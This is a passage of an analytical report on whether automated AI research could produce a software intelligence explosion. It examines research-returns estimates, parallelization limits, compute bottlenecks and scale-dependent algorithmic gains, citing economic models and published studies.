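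TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals are good. AI has done better in tests that compare predictions with what later happened. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. The outcomes of such predictions can be used to train AI, but the value of a research direction may take years to become clear.

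Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. They give making a model run faster as an example of such work, and designing a new model architecture as an example of work that is hard to check. OpenAI's figures only partly fit this. Its agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed three times in four at writing code to serve models, even though the speed of such code is easy to measure. Being able to measure results quickly evidently isn't enough when the task is to change a large, complicated system without breaking it. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

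*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges existing benchmarks and other evidence insufficient for forecasting automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Inside the companies, people still choose most of what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote up to August, and researchers interviewed for the November report still complained about the agents' judgement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This may already be changing. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas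 behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

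## Does AI labour grow faster than new ideas get harder to find?

Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers. The least certain part of that estimate is the figure of 500,000 tokens for a day of research, which comes from a single benchmark. An agent that spends weeks on a project, rereading long files and checking other agents' results, might use far more tokens for each day of human work it replaces. This is the main reason to take the tenfold margin of error seriously. But even 2 million AI researchers would be hundreds of times the current research staff.

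Acceleration depends less on the size of the AI workforce than on how fast it grows. If AI did all the research, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce 100-fold within months or years, according to Chan and colleagues. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and data, and they can't repeat those gains.

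### The idea-production equation

Economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the quality of the software, usually measured as algorithmic efficiency, and *dA/dt* is the rate at which research improves it. *E* is the amount of research labour, adjusted for skill and speed.

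The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage by which a fixed group of researchers improves it each year.

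With human researchers, *E* grows only when companies hire. With AI researchers, better software also means more labour. Suppose *A* measures the efficiency of running models. Doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *E* = *cA* for some constant *c*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

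The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. This is a special case of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, with 1 − β as the direct effect of past discoveries and λ as the strength of the self-improvement loop.

Most estimates of *r* measure the efficiency of *training* models instead, which makes the step from *A* to *E* less certain. Better training efficiency gives a company a more capable model rather than more copies of the same model. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this assumption questionable. It could be too cautious, because even a large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a brilliant one. Ord similarly argues that modelling growth in the number of researchers describes a "labour explosion"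 and gives something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### From 4.5 months to tenfold progress

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

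They take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how fast software is improving training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. For progress to become ten times as fast, *A* must double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

$$4.5\times\frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76}\approx17\ \text{months}$$

By then software would be about 500 times as efficient as at the start, which would probably not exhaust the possible improvements. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that after full automation, efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion before reaching its limits.

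The example is more aggressive than the AI 2027 timetable, because each doubling of the *pace* of progress takes half as long as the last, rather than about 0.7 times as long. If this continued, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, only two months after progress reached ten times its present pace. Chan and colleagues don't believe that would happen, and note that the equation was tested on growth of a few per cent a year. Ord shows that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. If the rate of improvement were proportional to *A* log *A* instead of a power of *A*, progress would still accelerate without end but never become infinite.

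The example also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in speed that would come from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats that jump as a separate effect, which would occur even if *r* were below 1 and progress slowed afterwards.

### How researchers estimate *r*

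When software improves at a steady rate, the gain from extra labour just cancels the loss from harder ideas. In the equation this means that λ times the growth rate of *E* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, so

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{\text{growth rate of }A}{\text{growth rate of }E}$$

If efficiency doubles twice while research labour doubles once, *r* is 2. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past human research, as long as they can measure both growth rates.

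Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for three fields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. They took the growth of *A* from earlier estimates of software progress and used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research labour, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. The table also shows an estimate for computer chess from a 2024 study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

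| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The ranges are 90% intervals for the first three fields and a 95% interval for chess. Only the interval for language models, the most relevant field, lies wholly above 1. Chess has the best data, because researchers can follow the ratings of chess programs from year to year. In the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that it was constant. The central estimate for chess is below 1, the threshold for an explosion, but chess is also the field that least resembles frontier AI research.

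Counting papers or authors measures labour poorly because it misses people at AI companies who train models without publishing, as well as ideas that arrive from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" that owe much to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out vision researchers. The effect on *r* depends on whether the missing labour grew faster or slower than the labour counted. Growth has probably been slower in universities than in companies, so an estimate based on company staff would go up if it included academics. Ho and Whitfill add that academic ideas may matter less because many might not work at the size of frontier models.

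Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, more than doubling annually, and spending on compute grew at about 1.3. Weighting compute at two thirds, its rough share of research spending, gives combined input growth of about 1.15. Dividing the growth rate of training efficiency, about 1.1, by this figure gives *r* ≈ 0.96. Dividing by staff growth alone would give about 1.3, so whether *r* is above or below the threshold depends on which inputs are counted. Growth in compute over the same years may also have pushed up the paper-based estimates.

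Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates count improvements in pre-training but not in post-training or in the tools that turn a model into an agent. In its 2025 report, Forethought therefore preferred a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of language models to the eight months that pre-training alone suggested. The report also collected evidence that progress varies widely. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, and every four months for Go. Close to half of the families of computer algorithms had hardly improved over several decades when applied to very large datasets.

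### Why λ should not be above 1

Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 for λ is the average of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and a thousandfold increase makes it about 16,000 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. Larger teams can sometimes divide work more efficiently, but this is unlikely to outweigh duplication at every size.

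Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic and attribute it to the data. A single average growth rate can be enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but it provides little information about either number separately. For example, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 fit the record about as well as λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505. Ho and Whitfill hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

That is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how fast, because the speed depends on the difference between the two exponents. If *r* stays at 1.4 and λ is 1, the highest value the usual assumption allows, tenfold progress takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. So even a correct estimate of *r* isn't enough to support a forecast of 17 months.

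A lower λ also shrinks the initial jump. A thousand times as much labour would speed up progress 32-fold if λ were 0.5. Forethought's later report assumes that full automation will at first speed up progress by 2 to 32 times.

### Other industries

In most fields, it has taken more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this in computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

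This is compatible with a high *r*, even though it sounds like strong evidence against an explosion. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so *r* was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of about a third. Current estimates for AI software fall between the two. But a high *r* isn't enough for an explosion, as chips show. Better chips made better design software possible, but people still did the research, so *E* did not grow in step with *A*.

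The comparison with AI is loose, because Bloom and colleagues calculated their number of researchers from research spending, which includes equipment as well as labour. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips would be increasing only its labour.

A direct way to measure how fast AI ideas get harder to find is to track the cost of the next improvement. METR (2026) has begun to do this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Repeating the measurement over several years would show how quickly that cost rises, without having to count papers.

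### How many researchers can work at once?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the idea-production equation implausibly allows a large enough workforce to make any amount of progress in an afternoon. A company that builds a second, identical factory makes twice as many goods, but a second research team that does exactly what the first one does only repeats its discoveries. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

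Part of the difficulty in AI research is that experiments take place in sequence. Each training run consists of calculations that depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but a long chain of steps still takes time. Researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them would each need useful work and would have to learn from one another's results as they go.

Trammell calls the tools that make this possible "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. At any moment, such tools can keep only a limited number of researchers usefully busy. The smaller of that limit and the actual number of researchers determines the pace of research.

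In a simplified version, the ceiling is proportional to *A*<sup>θ</sup>, where θ (theta) is the extent to which better software helps researchers work in parallel. Once the ceiling limits research, progress accelerates only if *r* × θ is above 1. With Chan and colleagues' *r* of 1.4, θ has to be above 0.72, so each doubling of efficiency must raise the ceiling by more than 65%. If the ceiling doubles each time, it never holds research back. If it rises by 80%, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises by 65%, progress continues at a steady rate, and below that it slows down.

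These outcomes roughly match the cases Trammell distinguishes. In his model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. He thinks the tools have usually kept up because the number of researchers grew slowly. That history is a poor guide to a workforce that grows 100-fold in a year or two.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy needs no training and can start with the same knowledge and read every experiment log. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that companies will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He still thinks automating research will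 probably produce a technological explosion, though its timing is harder to predict than the usual models imply.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, and recording when extra agents stop helping. The NanoGPT speedrun would suit this test. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in two weeks, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic lowered the human record for one version of the contest from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, or 2%. This took about 10,000 runs and about 14,000 hours of H200 time. The gain was small for so many runs, but without a comparison between groups of different sizes, we can't tell whether the agents duplicated each other's work or had few good ideas left to find.

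### Tasks that only people can do

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks what happens while people still do some of it. He starts from the premise that quantity can't always replace quality. The standard equation implies, implausibly in his view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

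He divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α (alpha). The tasks are complements, so neglecting one holds back the whole. However much AI labour is available, research output can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where *L* is the number of human researchers and σ (sigma) measures how far doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. If σ is 0, it can't at all. With 90% of tasks automated, research can then go at most ten times as fast as people could manage alone, the same limit as in the simple arithmetic for partly automated work. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. He took the figure from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy.

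For acceleration to continue, AI now has to improve in two ways. It has to become more *efficient*, producing more research per chip on the tasks it can already do, because otherwise the company spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. It also has to become more *capable*, taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

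The test for efficiency is *r*, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, where efficiency is measured by how cheaply companies can run models. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, so *r* is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability test requires the share of tasks that only people can do, which nobody has published in enough detail. Anthropic's index of its own research work gives only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By his estimate, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes 46% of the growth in task length to software and the rest to larger training runs, which could not be relied on in an explosion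 with a fixed supply of chips. The resulting measure of capability returns, which also has to be above 1 for an explosion, is 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew values for all the uncertain numbers 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, only capability improved fast enough, and in 7%, only efficiency did. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws, and this finding is more robust. It suggests that people's remaining tasks may matter less than how quickly AI gets cheaper to run.

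That conclusion depends heavily on a small set of tasks. Tadepalli used only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours to estimate how work is spread across long tasks. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. If the last tasks left to people are hard because nobody can score them, rather than because they are long, automation could stall while measured task lengths kept growing. Agents have done poorly at judging research proposals, which makes this a real possibility.

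Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past automation and future A.I.*, are more pessimistic about the economy as a whole. They fitted a similar model to the history of automation and found that growth accelerates very slowly, because "weak links", the tasks still done by people, limit output even when machines do most of the work. AI research may differ because its tasks are almost all digital and AI is taking them over much faster than machines took over work in the past.

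Tadepalli's model also has limits that matter for forecasts of fast progress. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and AI never takes over all the human tasks. If AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count this only as higher efficiency on that task, but much of the AI 2027 timetable depends on this superhuman research taste.

An *r* of 1.07 would produce a much gentler acceleration than the one in Chan and colleagues' example. With their β and their first doubling of 4.5 months, each doubling would take 95% as long as the last, and progress would take about seven years to become ten times as fast, instead of 17 months. By then, software would have to be about 100 trillion times as efficient as at the start, which is close to the upper end of what Forethought assumes is possible.

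## Can better software make up for a fixed stock of chips?

Most estimates of *r*, like Tadepalli's model, leave out the chips needed for experiments, although he acknowledges that these chips could be a strong complement to research labour. In a software intelligence explosion, a fixed stock of chips could slow progress by leaving researchers short of computing power to test their ideas. It could also slow progress because many past software improvements were *scale-dependent*, meaning that they gave their full benefit only in larger and larger training runs.

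### Where research compute goes

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to final training runs for models such as GPT-4.5. Both figures are rough. Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, but the accounts spread research costs over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The high end of each range gives a total cost of about $1.2 billion, which would still leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

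Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. Final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The MiniMax figure is particularly uncertain because about 40% of its final training spending went to one video model whose cost is poorly known. Companies behind the frontier can copy what worked elsewhere and skip some experiments, which might explain MiniMax's higher share. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show a pattern.

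Some of the rest of the money pays for synthetic data and for models that companies never release, rather than for testing ideas. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run. The split may have changed since 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and its agents now use a growing share of research compute. Still, companies probably wouldn't spend so much on exploration if good researchers could easily do without it. It is less clear how much of it a company could do without if it had a thousand times as many researchers.

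### How a shortage of experiments limits the pace

Economists use a constant-elasticity formula to describe inputs that only partly make up for one another. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

$$Y=\left[\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for research and *L* is the amount of human and AI labour, all set to 1 at today's levels. γ (gamma) is the weight given to compute. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one input can make up for a lack of the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and no amount of labour can raise the pace above a certain ceiling.

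Suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed at 1. With ten times the labour, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> is 10<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 0.63, so the bracket is 0.815. Raising that to the power −5 gives a pace 2.8 times today's. With 1,000 times the labour, the bracket falls to 0.626 and the pace rises to about 10 times today's. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32 times today's.

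| Labour compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

With a ceiling of 32, progress could still become several times faster as soon as AI took over the work, even using Chan and colleagues' lowest estimate of the number of AI researchers. Progress would then slow down as ideas got harder to find, because more labour could no longer compensate. The ceiling would rule out the speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 in the AI 2027 timetable.

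Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes, used figures from other industries to argue that the ceiling is low. In a study of American manufacturing, the substitution between labour and capital corresponded to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100.

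The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, an input's weight should equal its share of spending, a result that Cunningham and colleagues also rely on. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used a two-thirds share for compute. At a ρ of −0.2, that share lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, while a share of one third would raise it to 243.

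### What four companies' spending suggests

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution at AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. It equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

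Whitfill and Wu estimated two versions of the model. In the first, research depends on labour and total research compute, and the estimated σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the second, research depends on labour and the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated σ is then −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

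These opposite answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which is consistent with replacing staff with chips. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. If research depends on experiments that large, companies kept spending more on them even as their price rose, so they may have had no substitute.

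Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions:

| Variation | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively the same throughout. But with different compute prices, the estimate in the first column drops just below 1, which would make labour and compute mild complements even there. The second column looks steadier but rests on weaker data. Companies do not publish their research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in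 every year, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure.

Epoch AI's estimate of final training runs suggests that the true ratio is very different, with other research taking about nine times as much compute as final runs. The estimates of σ would not change if the ratio had always been nine, but both estimates could be wrong if it rose or fell over the decade. The wage data are also patchy, since many figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

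The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If labour and compute are substitutes, *r* has to be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1, so with a weight of a third, *r* would have to be above 3. If labour and compute are complements, an explosion happens only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

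### Do useful experiments have to grow with the largest models?

The company in the earlier example can test 100 ideas a day because it has 100,000 chips for experiments and each test takes 1,000. If each test uses a model as capable as last year's best, algorithms that are twice as efficient cut the chips needed per test to 500, and the company can run 200 tests a day. But if ideas have to be tested on a model close to this year's best, each test still takes 1,000 chips and the company can still run only 100 a day.

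Davidson thinks the first case is closer to the truth. Better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past, as Forethought's earlier report on automated research also notes. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, the two inputs grow at the same rate. Progress then accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, whether or not the inputs are complements.

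Whitfill and Wu reply that the gain cancels out if experiments have to stay near the frontier, because better algorithms make the experiments and the frontier model more powerful to the same degree. A company could avoid this by keeping its frontier model at the same level of ability for a while and training versions of it that need less and less compute. It would then have many more researchers of the same ability.

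Davidson also argues that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell. By the usual measures, however, progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, provided those measures are right. If part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, a slowdown in the discovery of new ideas could have gone unnoticed.

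A company can also get more from its compute by running experiments on small models. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a multiplier for this. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed multiplier changes neither their estimates nor the conditions for an intelligence explosion, because labour keeps growing and the supply of experiments does not. To make a difference, the multiplier would have to keep rising, so AI would have to get steadily better at predicting how large models behave from ever smaller ones. Davidson expects AI to do this, and to design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

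Davidson also doubts that economists' estimates of ρ apply to such extreme cases. The estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks. The estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best. Their median guess was that progress would go six times as fast.

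Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds low ceilings hard to believe. If the ceiling were below 10, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make today's algorithms improve ten times as fast. His judgement is an intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. With 1,000 times the labour, algorithms would already improve 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0, although he thinks values in this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

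Recent evidence makes the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour is useless without a matching rise in experiments, unlikely. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which would be hard to explain if that bottleneck held. However, a speed-up of less than twofold is consistent with every column of the table above, so it is weak evidence about how large the speed-up could become.

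### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of past efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements, including the switch from the earlier LSTM design to transformers, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

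The team began to find the missing gains when it compared models of different sizes. It trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The error that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. Halving this error therefore takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a transformer, so each halving makes the transformer's advantage about 18 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, the size of notable training runs in 2023, gives an advantage of 352-fold.

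Another scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which became known as the Chinchilla rule. The two rules perform about equally well over the range Kaplan's team tested, but their results diverge beyond it. By 2023, the gain from using the Chinchilla rule instead of the earlier one was about 3.7-fold.

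These two changes, together with smaller gains that don't depend on size, give a total improvement of about 3,360-fold. The two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. Someone who had used only 10<sup>16</sup> operations throughout would have gained about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law provides over a decade.

The totals are very uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues extended their trends to training runs roughly 100,000 times larger than their own. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Their analysis also ends in 2023 and does not test better data or reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale could matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network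 for each token, as a constant twofold gain, but other studies put the gain at 7-fold or 20-fold and rising with compute. No one has made a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, though small models seem to benefit from it much less than large ones.

Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, a measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute. Its efficiency rises about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, a ratio that Gundlach and colleagues assume is constant. The apparent progress against the LSTM comes entirely from using old ideas in larger runs.

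Small experiments can be informative, but they can also mislead. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because it came from small models, and a better one took two years to appear. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might even look harmful in small tests and help in large ones. Yet they detected the transformer's growing advantage in three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, by comparing several small sizes instead of relying on one. The direction of the trend was clear, but they couldn't tell how large the advantage would become.

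### What happens to *r* when training runs stop growing

The usual model takes an AI system's capability, *C*, to be the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, *C* = *A* × *T*. Doubling *A* then helps as much as doubling *T*, and software can make up for a lack of chips indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's results show conclusively that this model is wrong. To illustrate the alternative, they give an extreme case:

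$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

The expression min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of the two values. If *A* and *T* both start at 10, *C* is 100. If research then doubles *A* to 20 while training compute stays at 10, *C* remains 100 because the smaller value is still 10. The company has better algorithms but no training run large enough to benefit from them. If it then doubles *T* as well, *C* rises to 400. With *T* fixed, capability cannot exceed *T*<sup>2</sup>, however many AI researchers are at work.

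The real effect is probably less extreme. In its notes, Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare progress at the frontier with progress at a constant 10<sup>18</sup> operations of training compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the frontier and about every 13 months at constant compute, so progress was roughly half as fast when training compute didn't grow.

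Because *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, halving the rate of software progress halves *r*. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.4 becomes 0.7, and full automation no longer makes progress accelerate. If β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes nine months instead of 4.5, each later doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before. A 32-fold gain in efficiency would then take about six years, compared with 14 months in the original example.

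Whether an explosion is still expected after this correction depends on the starting estimate. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central figure for language models, 1.89, gives 0.95, just below the threshold. Halving the top of their range, 3.21, gives 1.6, which is above it. Halving may also be too small a correction, because nearly all the progress that remained at the constant size came from one invention, the transformer. Without it, the doubling time would be far longer than 13 months.

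In reply to their own extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew their runs would keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift directed technical change. Academics have wanted such algorithms for years, so the slow progress at small sizes is some evidence against this reply. But academics have had far less money and labour than an automated AI company would have.

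Past progress may also be a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. Forethought's notes suggest that each increase in training compute makes new improvements possible, and that later sets of improvements could be richer than earlier ones. If an intelligence explosion began with training runs of 10<sup>32</sup> operations, there might be many useful algorithms left to find that offer no benefit at 10<sup>27</sup>.

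A company with a fixed stock of chips could also do larger training runs. If final runs use only about 10% of its research compute, it could make its largest run up to ten times bigger by stopping all its other research computing. That would bring some of the gains that depend on scale, but only once, and it would leave the AI researchers no compute for experiments.

### How well can anyone measure software progress?

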